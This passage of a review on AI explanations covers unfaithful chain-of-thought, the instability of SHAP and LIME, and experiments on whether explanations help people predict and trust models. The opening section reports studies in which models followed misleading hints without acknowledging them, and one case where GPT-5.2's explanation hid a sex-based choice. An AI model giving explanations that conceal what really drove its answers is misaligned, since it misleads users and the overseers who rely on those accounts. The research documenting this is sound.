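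The models' answers showed that the false hints had influenced them, but a doctor would not have learned this from the explanation. She might have learned it from the hidden reasoning that many recent models write before the visible answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which 12 such models had followed a misleading hint. More than half of the acknowledgements of the hint appeared only in the hidden reasoning. In 11.8% of cases, the models mentioned the hint in neither the reasoning nor the answer. Even that doesn't prove the reasoning unfaithful, according to *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), because a hint can shape the written reasoning without being named in it.

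Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, took a different approach. If an explanation is faithful, they argue, it should help a reader predict what the model will do with similar cases. Their readers were five other language models, which predicted the answers of 18 models on real records, such as those of heart patients, with and without the explanations. To score the explanations, they calculated how much of the possible improvement the readers achieved:

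$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

A rise from 80% to 85%, for example, is a quarter of the possible improvement. The explanations achieved 11% to 37% of it, depending on the model, so they contained some information about how the models decide. But 5% to 15% of them misled all five readers. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a preference for not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Among the commercial models, the larger ones did not give clearly more faithful explanations, so we can't assume that newer models will solve the problem.

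How a developer asks for the explanation also matters. In Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), reasoning written before the answer improved another model's predictions far more than a justification written afterwards. Kalyvas and colleagues asked models to edit a text just enough to change their own verdict on it. When the models first identified their key reasons, the edits matched human reasons better but changed the verdict less reliably. A reviewer who judged the edits by how sensible they looked would therefore have preferred the less faithful ones.

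### Unstable and conflicting explanations

LIME works from randomly altered copies of the case, so running it twice can give two different explanations of the same output. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) was an early warning about this. Patel recently measured this instability, along with a less obvious source of instability. He trained a model to predict from census data whether people earn more than $50,000. Then, without changing the model, he rounded each person's age to the middle of an age band before the model received it. Developers often group ages like this for reasons unrelated to explanations.

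The rounding changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of the 120 people Patel examined. But for 45% to 94% of them, depending on the bands, the prediction stayed the same while SHAP's figure for age changed by much more than it does between repeated runs. LIME's figures often changed no more than they do between runs, partly because they were already 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP's.

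These results are less alarming for someone who reads only the order of the factors, which hardly changed. Some change in the figure for age is also reasonable when the model receives a different age. But comparing the exact numbers can mislead. If a loan officer compares "+12 for age" with last year's "+7", the difference may come from a change in how the bank stores dates of birth.

Other methods are unstable too. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* cites experiments in which imperceptible changes to an image altered the saliency map. When Bolla and colleagues asked a language model the same question ten times, the lists of clinical facts it cited overlapped very little between runs, even though the answer was usually the same. Some of that variation may come from the model wording the same facts differently.

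Different methods also give conflicting explanations of the same output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median agreement between methods was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means that two methods rank the inputs in the same order and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. It was therefore fairly ordinary for the intensive care clinicians in Australia to see two conflicting lists for one patient.

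Sarpong and Commey attribute many of these disagreements to choices that users never see, such as what an "absent" input means or which baseline the method compares with. The figures of 30 and 20 from SHAP and nearly 40 and 30 from a narrow LIME both correctly describe the same score. An expert who saw both could work out that the two findings reinforce each other. But a clinician who sees two lists without being told what each one measures can only conclude that at least one is wrong, or pick the one she prefers.

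Explanations can also differ because the underlying models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models of different types that make the same predictions and finds that SHAP can still explain those predictions differently. Two models can compute the same output in different ways, so this isn't necessarily a fault in SHAP. A hospital that replaces its model with an equally accurate one may therefore see different reasons given for similar scores.

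### Models that people can read directly

Many of these problems disappear if the system is simple enough to read. Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". If a score starts at 10 and adds 30 points for finding A and 20 for finding B, a clinician who crosses out B knows that the score will fall by 20. She can work this out without a second program that might misrepresent how the first one works.

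The usual objection to simple models is that they can be less accurate. Suppose the true risks are 10, 30, 20 and 60, as in the Shapley example, and the four kinds of patient are equally common. The simple sum that fits them best starts at 5 and adds 30 for A and 20 for B. It gives 5, 35, 25 and 55, so it is wrong by 5 points for every patient. An extra rule that adds points when both findings are present would correct this, and the model would still be easy to read. With 20 findings, though, there are 190 possible pairs, and a developer has to decide which to include. Careful work of this kind can produce a readable model that performs as well as an opaque one, but it may not succeed.

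Readable models are harder still to build for images. A sum over a million pixels is no easier to understand than a neural network, so the model needs meaningful inputs, such as the size and shape of a nodule. Either a person has to measure these first or another network does, and users can't read that network. Ordinary inputs cause the same problem when there are too many of them. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can follow a weighted sum with hundreds or thousands of terms, even if every weight is visible.

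Readers can misunderstand a short model too. For example, someone who saw that each child lowers the Allegheny score might expect large families to get low scores, forgetting the extra adults in those families. An organisation may also prefer that its staff can't read the model, as Allegheny County did.

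## Experiments on predicting what a system will do

A clinician can work out a simple points-based score before running the software. With an opaque system, she has to predict the output from experience with it, and explanations of earlier outputs might help. To test this, researchers show people some cases with the system's outputs and explanations, then ask them to predict its output for other cases. The fairest comparison is with people who saw the same cases and outputs without explanations, since people can learn a good deal from cases and outputs alone.

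### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Forward simulation means predicting the system's output for a new case. In the counterfactual simulation used in these experiments, a person sees a case and the system's output for it, then predicts the output for an altered version. This is easier to run with many people than asking them to change the inputs until the output changes. Suppose a patient with findings A and B has just set off an alert. Predicting whether the next patient, who has only A, will set one off is forward simulation, while predicting whether the first patient would still have set one off without B is counterfactual simulation. A nurse who discovers that a heart-rate sensor had slipped faces the counterfactual task, because she wants to know whether the alert would have fired with the correct reading.

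Both tasks can easily give misleading results. An explanation of the case people have to predict may reveal the answer. A LIME display, for example, can include the system's predicted probability. Researchers can avoid this by explaining other cases or, in the counterfactual task, only the original one. People can also score well without knowing anything about the system, by working out the true answer and assuming that the system will get it right. To prevent this, researchers can choose cases so that the system is wrong on half of them and someone who always gives the true answer scores only 50%.

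Scoring predictions is harder when a system has many possible outputs. A hotline screener who predicts 17 when the score is 18 probably understands the tool better than one who predicts 3, but both get no credit if only exact predictions count. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, when 86 people predicted which of 36 squares a game-playing program would choose. They propose giving partial credit based on how highly the program rated the square a person picked. Most experiments described below avoid the problem by using systems with only two outputs.

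### Film reviews and incomes

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) reports an experiment that much of the later work builds on. Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Another predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Both networks were normally right a little over 80% of the time, but Hase and Bansal picked the cases so that half the outputs were wrong.

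In the forward test, students studied 16 cases with the true answers and the network's outputs. They then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new cases without looking back at the study cases. Next, they studied the same 16 cases again with explanations and repeated their predictions for the same new cases. The counterfactual test had no study phase. Students saw up to 32 cases with the network's outputs and predicted its output for an altered version of each, first without explanations and then with them.

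Each test used one of five kinds of explanation, and ten students took a second test with a different kind and the other type of data. LIME listed up to five inputs with their weights. Anchor gave a rule, such as a word whose presence made the output very likely. The prototype method showed the most similar typical case, and the decision-boundary method showed a series of small edits, the last of which flipped the output. The fifth kind was a display that combined the other four.

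Without explanations, students correctly predicted 62.7% of outputs for reviews and 70.7% for incomes, where guessing would give 50%. LIME raised the figure for incomes by 11.3 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points. The prototype method raised scores on the counterfactual test by 9.5 points, with a similar margin. None of the other gains was statistically significant. LIME added only 1 point on reviews, and the composite display added only 0.3 points on incomes even though it included LIME.

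Even the two significant gains need some caution. Hase and Bansal report 20 comparisons, ten by type of data and ten by type of test. If explanations had no effect and the comparisons were independent, two or more would reach significance about a quarter of the time. They aren't independent, though, because both sets of ten divide up the same answers. But the margins of error are so wide that the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of 5 points.

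The fixed order is another possible problem, because some of the improvement could have come from practice. By the second round, students had already seen the test cases, and in the forward test they had also seen the study cases twice. But practice probably didn't add much. In the forward test, four of the five groups improved by less than a point or got slightly worse, even with the extra practice and the explanations.

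One review question shows how an explanation can help. The network had classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. Students had to predict its output for a version that replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and made a few smaller changes. LIME gave large positive weights to "funny" and "moment", which both remained, and a small negative weight to "sucks". With LIME or the prototype method, five of six answers were right, up from three of six. In another review, Anchor explained a positive output with the single word "bittersweet". Changing the review to say "teary" instead made the output negative. Anchor's rule covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it gave students no guidance about the altered version.

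Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had given its output. Hase and Bansal found no sign that these ratings predicted whether a student would get the next answer right. For reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −3 and +5 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. The composite display was among the highest rated but produced no clear gain in prediction accuracy. The German cardiologists who ranked a bar chart first expressed a similar kind of opinion, so their ranking is weak evidence that the chart would help them predict what the model will do.

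### Questions about pictures

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) compared experience with explanations more directly. The system answered questions about pictures, such as "Is it raining?", by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. Each of 280 crowd workers saw a single question paired with 100 different pictures. Some workers predicted whether the system would answer correctly, while others predicted its exact answer. The feedback groups learned what the system had done after each of the first 50 pictures. Nobody got feedback on the last 50.

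Workers without feedback correctly predicted whether the system would succeed or fail 63% of the time, and feedback raised this by 13 points. Feedback helped more when workers had to predict the system's exact answer, raising their accuracy from 21% to 51%. Part of this gain came from learning how the system phrased its answers. For example, it answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" instead of a clock time, which workers could hardly have guessed in advance. But someone who knew only the system's most common answer to each question would have scored 31%, so the workers must also have learned how its answers depended on the picture.

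The explanations made no significant difference. Workers saw a chart of the system's confidence in its top five answers, a map of its attention or a Grad-CAM heat map. Some workers also got feedback, and others did not. Most saw the explanation for the same picture whose answer they were predicting, which should have made the task easier. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

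The confidence chart may have contained too little information to learn from. A small network trained on the system's confidence in all 1,000 answers predicted its failures with 81% accuracy. With only the top five, the network's accuracy was 61%, barely better than the 58% from always predicting success.

The workers did, however, get much better feedback than most professionals do. After every practice picture, they found out immediately what the system had answered or whether it had been right. A nurse who hears back about only a third of her patients, and only some days later, would learn more slowly.

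People don't always learn much from examples alone either. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds whether a network would detect a cat, or a horse, in a new photograph. For each photograph, participants could see how the network had classified 12 similar ones. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples. Those who saw the maps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045).

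Both scores are poor. Someone who always answered yes would have scored 71%, because the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 test photographs, counting false alarms. Participants had some evidence of this from the examples, since the network had reported the animal in nine of every 12, but they seem to have relied instead on whether they could see the animal themselves. They expected the network to be right 67% of the time, but Alqaraawi and colleagues had chosen photographs on which it was right only 43% of the time. As a result, participants predicted fewer than half of its errors.

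The maps led participants to mention legs and outlines more often, and background and colour less often, when they described what the network used. But people can know that legs matter without knowing whether the network will find them in a dark photograph taken from behind. Alqaraawi and colleagues also point out that a map can't highlight general properties such as contrast, so it may draw attention away from them when they matter.

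### Where heat maps helped

Heat maps did much better in two of the three experiments in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021). The researchers recruited 1,150 crowd workers and gave each person only one kind of display, because they thought Hase and Bansal's fixed order could bias the results. Participants studied five pictures with the network's outputs, then predicted its output for seven new pictures without any explanation. They did this three times.

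The experiments used three tasks. In the first, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, because it had learned from a biased set of pictures. In the second, a network classified leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The third used two species of fox that a standard network often confused. The table gives the share of outputs people predicted correctly, with the most useful of six heat-map methods for each task.

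| Task | Display | After 5 pictures | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | No heat map | 56% | 66% | 63% |
| Husky or wolf | Grad-CAM | 78% | 86% | 84% |
| Leaves | No heat map | 70% | 77% | 79% |
| Leaves | Plain gradient | 83% | 89% | 82% |
| Foxes | No heat map | 59% | 62% | 59% |
| Foxes | Plain gradient | 62% | 60% | 58% |

In the husky and leaf tasks, people who had these heat maps did better after five pictures than people without them did after 15. Explanations are supposed to reduce how much experience people need, and here they did. But 15 pictures is very few, and people without the maps might have caught up after a hundred.

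The table also slightly overstates how much heat maps help, because the best method for each task was chosen after the results were known. Plain gradients worked best for leaves but gave no significant benefit with huskies. Only SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the picture, helped significantly with both. A hospital would have to choose a method in advance, without knowing which kind of task it had.

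A control group saw maps that marked whatever was visually striking in the picture, without using the network. This group did about as well as people with no map, or slightly worse, so the network-based maps don't seem to have worked just by making people look more carefully.

Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed with foxes because they don't show what the network detected in the highlighted areas, which is also why a bright spot on a lung scan can be hard to interpret. A bright patch on the snow reveals the whole rule, which someone looking at the animal might never have considered, but a bright patch on a fox's ear is much less informative because both species have ears. Across the three tasks, heat maps helped less when the highlighted areas looked more alike in the two classes, though three tasks are too few to settle the matter. If the idea is right, an explanation should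 be most useful when a system relies on something crude that its users wouldn't think of, such as whether a doctor has ordered a blood culture.

Colin and colleagues used a removal test to score how faithful each method's maps were. Methods with better scores were no more useful to people, and possibly slightly less useful. A faithful map can still be too intricate to read, and the removal test also has problems. So a vendor who reports a high faithfulness score hasn't shown that the explanation will help anyone predict the system.

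Two other experiments found that explanations do not always help people more than examples do. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) generated artificial pictures so that they knew exactly which attributes a network used, and asked 240 people to identify those attributes. People who only compared pictures with the network's outputs did better than people given explanations based on concepts. People given counterfactual pictures did about as well overall as those who only compared pictures with outputs, and better on some attributes. The experiment tested whether people knew what the network used, but not whether they could predict its output.

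*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) compared synthetic images with real photographs as ways of showing people what a part of a network responds to. Software had optimised the synthetic images to activate that part strongly, and the photographs also activated it strongly. People then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time with the synthetic images, but were more accurate, faster and more confident with the photographs. The photographs were examples of the network's behaviour, though software had selected the most informative ones.

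### Reasons written by language models

A written explanation might help where a heat map on a fox's ear fails, because it can describe what mattered in a decision as well as where it was. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* with 28 volunteers, who saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a related follow-up question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

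Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700. This difference could easily be due to chance, and Hong and Roth don't report a significance test for it. Confidence rose far more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. These figures suggest that explanations made people more confident and may have made them slightly more accurate. They are weaker support for Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations help people predict the model.

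The volunteers' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up. For example, one explanation mentioned programmes that provide free or cheap school lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer used this to predict an answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Explanations could also mislead. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, so a volunteer wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The hardest follow-ups changed a premise, for example by asking about a president of France instead of a king. Volunteers got 36% of these right without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than chance.

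Hong and Roth also gave the prediction task to two language models, which improved much more with explanations than people did. The weaker model improved by about 31 percentage points on average and the stronger by about 15. The models gained more partly because they started from a lower base. On follow-ups that added some background facts, the weaker model was right 41% of the time without explanations, while the volunteers were right on 76% of a smaller set. It also seems that the models could decline to guess, so some of their improvement may come from answering more often.

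In a later experiment, Hong and Roth used a model as the reader and tested which kinds of content helped it predict systems' answers. The systems answered questions about a passage, and the reader predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage. Naming the most important word in the passage changed the reader's accuracy by about a point or less in either direction. Quoting the most important sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points. When another model rewrote the evidence as a fluent explanation, the gain was only about 2 points. If people respond similarly, a list such as "heart rate, white-cell count, recent operation" may be too brief to help a nurse predict much, and rewriting it as fluent prose wouldn't fix that.

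The largest test, by Mayne and colleagues, also used models as readers. It covered 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Its measure, the normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that readers achieve. A rise in accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, for example, is a gain of 30%. This makes it easier to compare systems that were not equally predictable to begin with, but it also makes the effects sound larger. The gains of 11% to 37% across the 18 models correspond to 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy.

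The benefit of explanations also varied widely between subjects. Explanations achieved 43% of the possible improvement for diabetes cases but only 6% for moral dilemmas, and for some combinations of model and subject they had no clear benefit or made predictions worse. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a language model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. For two of the models, Mayne and colleagues calculated that a reader who knew the model's most likely answer to every question could achieve 78% and 91% of the possible improvement. Readers who had the explanations achieved about 35%, so most of the shortfall has some other cause.

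In the study by Mayne and colleagues, about 13% to 15% of explanations from the two smallest models listed misled all five readers, compared with 6% to 9% of those from the commercial models. In the income task, readers were no more likely to go wrong when a person's race or sex changed, as they might have been if the models were hiding the influence of those traits. They went wrong more often when education or occupation changed, which suggests that the models described poorly how they used ordinary, relevant facts.

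Mayne and colleagues also tested whether the source of the explanation mattered by replacing each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Readers still achieved most of the gain, which fell from 36% to 32% for the GPT-5 family and from 30% to 28% for Claude. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own reasoning that an outsider lacks. But roughly nine-tenths of the gain came from content that an outsider could supply, such as the usual reasons for giving that answer. Hong and Roth found the same pattern in their later experiment, where one model's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of other models' answers by 18.

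This limits what a professional can conclude from the gains about her own system. An outsider's reasons help readers predict a model that behaves as most models do. If her system has an unusual fault, such as treating asthma as a sign of lower risk, generic medical reasons would lead her to expect the wrong output. Only an explanation that reflects how her own system works could help her anticipate the error, and Mayne and colleagues found that such explanations had only a small advantage on average.

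### Can language models stand in for people?

Researchers use language models as readers because people are slow and expensive. Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed a new worker for every test, since anyone who had already seen the system would have had an advantage. A language model can make thousands of predictions, each with no record of the earlier ones, but it may make them differently from how people do.

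In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested this on systems that classify text, for example by the profession of the person described or the emotion expressed. The reader saw only the category names and the text, without explanations or examples of the system's behaviour. On several datasets, the reader still predicted more than 70% of the outputs. Half the system's outputs were wrong, so always giving the correct category would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, the reader had to match at least 40% of the system's errors. Apparently the same texts were difficult for both the reader and the system.

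Adding explanations made fairly little difference to the readers' scores. Three of the four readers tested gained slightly, while the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, tended to do worse. Readers made mostly the same predictions whichever explanations they had. In one test, a method that described dentists with words like "professor" and "faculty" scored exactly the same as one that used "teeth" and "dentistry". Explicitly telling readers to imitate the system generally lowered their scores. Poché and colleagues infer that the readers were mainly solving the classification task themselves, but add that this doesn't prove the readers ignored the explanations. The explanations helped most when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

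Hiding the category names means that the reader has to predict "Class 1" or "Class 2" and can't just classify the text, but Poché and colleagues found that this creates a new loophole. They made up an explanation that only named the category, such as "surgeon" for "Class 1". It revealed nothing about how the system worked, but it beat every real method they compared it with because readers learned from it what the labels meant.

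These results don't carry over directly to the experiment by Mayne and colleagues. Poché and colleagues used forward simulation and fairly small models that didn't reason before answering, whereas Mayne and colleagues used counterfactual pairs and included some stronger readers. Mayne and colleagues also compared each reader's score with the same reader's score without explanations, so prior knowledge counted in both scores, and a reader that ignored the explanations would have shown no gain. The gains are therefore real, but they may partly reflect help with the task itself, as the swapped explanations also suggest.

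People may not gain as much from the explanations as model readers do. In Hong and Roth's first experiment, a model reader and the volunteers made the same yes-or-no prediction only about 60% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected from random guessing. A model also reads every word of an explanation, while the breast radiologists at Urbanside had less than three minutes per patient. Hong and Roth acknowledge in their later paper that it is still unclear how closely model readers match people.

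Poché and colleagues recommend using more cases in which the system is wrong, choosing tasks that the reader can't solve from general knowledge, and including a deliberately empty explanation as a check. The first and third would also improve tests with people. A hospital could show nurses past cases in which half the alerts were false, giving some nurses the list of factors and others an equally long list of routine facts about the patient. It could then compare how well the two groups predict the next alerts.

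## Experiments that compare explanations with experience as sources of trust

Researchers can give some people reasons for a system's outputs, others the outcomes of earlier cases, and others both or neither. Comparing these groups can show whether people come to trust the system through its explanations or through experience of its results, and whether that trust improves their decisions. Experiments on prediction don't show this, because whether a nurse can predict the next alert doesn't determine whether they trust the system.

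### Explanations and feedback in one experiment

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, compared explanations with experience as sources of trust in two experiments, with 800 lay people from one online recruitment site and 711 from another. Participants used a slider from 0% to 100% to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They saw each couple's ages and races, their ratings of each other on qualities such as attractiveness and sincerity, and a score for how similar their interests were.

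Participants first judged 12 couples without a model's help, two of them for practice. They then saw the same couples with the model's predictions and could revise their answers. The model was right about 79% of the time on couples outside its training data, and its predictions were more accurate on average than the participants' first answers.

One group saw only the prediction. A second group also saw a bar chart of the inputs that mattered most to the model in general, calculated with SHAP. A third group saw the prediction and a bar chart of the inputs that mattered most for the couple in question, calculated with LIME. In each group, the researchers gave some people outcome feedback by showing them, after each final answer, whether the couple had gone on a second date.

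Ahn and colleagues measured trust by weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from her first answer towards the system's:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{system's answer} - \text{first answer}}$$

Suppose a participant first says 40%, the model says 80%, and she settles on 60%. She has moved 20 of the 40 points, so her weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 1 if she adopted the model's answer and 0 if she kept her own. Going past the model's answer to 90% would give 1.25, which the researchers call overshooting, and moving away from it to 30% would give −0.25, which they call contradicting. They left out answers that started within 15 points of the model's, because the slider moved in steps of five and a small gap makes the ratio erratic. Under Lee and See's definitions, weight of advice measures reliance rather than trust.

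Feedback raised weight of advice by a clearly significant amount in both experiments, about 0.30 standard deviations in the first and 0.27 in the second. The four estimates for the two kinds of chart ranged from 0.09 to 0.15. Only one was significant, and the effect of the charts depended on where the researchers set the 15-point cut-off. Combining a chart with feedback did not detectably change the effect of either.

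Ahn and colleagues conclude that explanations led to no robust improvement in trust, which is fair for each experiment taken separately. But the charts may still have had an effect. All four estimates are positive, and pooling the two experiments gives an increase of about 0.13 standard deviations for each kind of chart, which would be significant. The pooled effect of feedback is more than twice as large, at 0.29.

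Feedback unsurprisingly did more. A chart showing that attractiveness ratings drive the predictions gives a lay person little reason to think the predictions are right, whereas outcomes show directly whether they are. The charts also do not seem to have helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones. Such help could have left average trust unchanged, by raising trust in the right predictions and lowering it in the wrong ones, but it would have made people's final answers more accurate, and the charts had no significant effect on accuracy in either experiment.

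In the exit survey, nobody in any group reported difficulty understanding the AI system, not even those who had seen no explanation of it. The answers are therefore probably a poor measure of what people had understood.

### Why more trust added little accuracy

Feedback reduced people's error only slightly, by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and about 0.05 in the second, where the result was not significant. A more noticeable improvement would be expected, because feedback made people rely more on a model that was usually more accurate than they were.

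To find the reason, Ahn and colleagues examined the spread of people's answers. With feedback, the share of answers that overshot the model's rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that contradicted the model rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. The share that stayed between the person's first answer and the model's fell from 88% to 72%. Feedback therefore produced more answers that were nearly right and more that were badly wrong.

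Averaging the weight of advice hides cases where people overshoot the model's answer or move away from it. A person who moves halfway to the model's answer on two couples averages 0.5, as does a person who overshoots on one couple (1.5) and moves away on the other (−0.5).

Contradicting a better predictor is usually a mistake, but overshooting, or moving past its prediction, is harder to judge. Ahn and colleagues measured error as the distance between a person's final answer and the outcome, which they counted as 100% or 0%. If 70% of couples like this one want a second date, an answer of 70% will be off by 42 points on average, while an answer of 100% will be off by only 30, so this measure favours exaggeration. The participants' bonus depended instead on squared error, which is lowest on average for an answer of 70%. In the researchers' fitted curve, error kept falling until weight of advice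 reached about 2, as when someone goes from 40% to 80% after the model says 60%. Their conclusion that overshooting harmed accuracy therefore seems to hold only for extreme cases.

People also reacted strongly to single cases. When following the model had just made someone's answer worse, they relied on it less for the next couple, and their next answer tended to be less accurate. But a model that is right 79% of the time gets about one couple in five wrong, and an error on one couple is almost no help in predicting whether it will be wrong about the next.

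Feedback seems to have taught people that the model was good, but not when it was wrong. They had little chance to learn that, because a model this accurate makes only two or three mistakes in 12 cases. Weight of advice would not have measured this knowledge, since someone who copies every answer scores 1 each time, whether or not she knows anything about the model.

### Stated and observed accuracy

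People can also learn how accurate a system is from a stated figure. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) compared how stated accuracy and the accuracy people see in use affect their trust. In the first experiment, 1,994 people each made 40 yes-or-no predictions about speed daters. After each prediction, they saw a model's prediction and could switch to it.

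The researchers told some people that the model had been right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of an earlier set of cases, and gave others no accuracy figure. Everyone saw the same predictions. After 20 cases, each person saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

Before this screen, people who had heard 90% or 95% switched to the model's answer more often than the rest. Those who had heard 60% or 70% behaved much like those who had heard no figure. The stated figure accounted for about 6% of the variation in switching before the screen but only 1.4% after it. In later experiments, the model's score on the screen varied from 55% to 100%. A higher score led people to follow the model more in the next 20 cases, whatever figure they had heard at the start.

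Participants probably gave the score on the screen too much weight. The stated accuracy figures came from tests on 500 cases, although participants knew only that the test set was large. Suppose a model is right in 475 of 500 test cases and then in 16 of 20 new ones. If the new cases are like the old, its overall record is still 94%, and the 20 cases should hardly change anyone's opinion of it. But if the new cases may be different, the recent score should count for more. A score of 11 out of 20, for example, would be a strong sign that a model described as 90% accurate was less accurate on the new cases.

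This "observed accuracy" also differed from a nurse's experience on the ward. Participants never learned which of the 20 predictions were right, so the screen in effect gave them a second stated accuracy figure, this time for cases they had just seen. That figure could change how much they trusted the model overall, but it couldn't show them where the model went wrong.

The screen did let people compare the model's performance with their own, and this seems to have affected their trust. Agreement with the model rose in every group, even among people who had been told it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had scored as well as the model. Yin and colleagues suggest asking people to make their own predictions before they start using a model, so that they know how good they are at the task. A nurse can't learn this from her work if the alerts reach her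 before she has thought about the patient.

*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) repeated the design with 1,224 people and added the model's confidence in each prediction. Raising the model's score on the screen from 55% to 95% increased switching by 0.75 standard deviations, while raising the stated accuracy from 60% to 90% increased it by only 0.19. The first change was somewhat larger, 40 points against 30, but not by enough to explain the difference in switching.

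Higher confidence made people think that a prediction was more likely to be right, but after the screen it had no detectable effect on whether they followed it. Rechkemmer and Yin compared people who saw generally high confidence with people who saw generally low confidence, so their main results don't show whether anyone used confidence to pick out errors. Confidence was the only information that differed from case to case and could have helped people decide which predictions to doubt, but in three of the four models it was only weakly related to whether the prediction was right.

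*The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (Chen, Mishler and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to comparing reading about a system with using it. In two experiments, people looked for phishing emails with the help of an automated detector. The researchers varied how reliable the detector was, whether people knew its reliability in advance and whether they got feedback. Feedback brought both people's reported trust and their behaviour closer to the detector's real reliability. A description of its reliability raised only reported trust. Research on the description–experience gap mostly concerns rare events, and Chen and colleagues take their result as evidence of a similar gap for common ones.

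Yin and colleagues, by contrast, found that a stated accuracy figure did change behaviour, at least until people saw a score. The two results may be compatible, because Chen and colleagues tested whether describing a system's reliability helps at all, while in Yin and colleagues' experiment only the high figures had much effect. A vendor's leaflet that gives an accuracy of 70% may change nothing, and one that gives 95% may lose most of its influence after the first few weeks.

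### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

Many professionals have no reliable figure for a system's accuracy and don't find out promptly whether its answers were right. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people in that situation judge a system by how often it agrees with them. They first used a pilot study to find speed-dating cases on which most people confidently gave the same answer, though that answer was sometimes wrong. In the main experiment, people worked through 20 such cases, without learning the model's accuracy, alongside a model that gave the popular answer in 40%, 70% or all of them.

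The more often the model had agreed with people, the more they relied on it in ten further cases. In a second experiment, the researchers told people the model's overall accuracy after the first 20 cases. From then on, people's reliance on the model depended mostly on that figure and no longer on agreement. In a third experiment, people's confidence also mattered. When the model disagreed with them on cases they felt sure about, they relied on it less if it had mostly agreed with them on other cases they felt sure about. Their reliance did not fall if they had been unsure of the cases on which it agreed.

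How well agreement indicates a system's accuracy depends on how much the user knows. Suppose a doctor is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases and the system's errors are unrelated to hers. She will agree in 82% of cases with a system that is right 90% of the time, and in 58% with one that is right 60% of the time, so she can tell the two apart fairly quickly. If she is right only 55% of the time, the figures are 54% and 51%, and she learns almost nothing from agreement. The lay people in the speed-dating experiments were close to that level. In the first half of the experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin, participants' unaided answers were right 54% of the time.

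Even an expert can misjudge a system that makes the same mistakes she does. If a doctor is wrong in 10% of cases, a perfect system disagrees with her in those cases, which are the ones where she needs it. But if she judges systems by how often they agree with her, she will prefer one that copies all her judgments, including the wrong ones, and is no use to her. The German cardiologists who liked a bar chart because it matched their clinical experience were using a similar test.

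### Reasons from an adviser that is wrong

In the chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues, people without feedback followed a consistently wrong adviser about as often as a consistently right one. One of these experiments, with 420 students, separated the effect of reasons from that of a track record. Each student got advice on five questions. Some discussed each question with the chatbot, which argued for its answer, while others saw only a one-line hint that named an answer. For the first four questions, the advice was always right for some students and always wrong for others, and half the students saw the correct answer each time.

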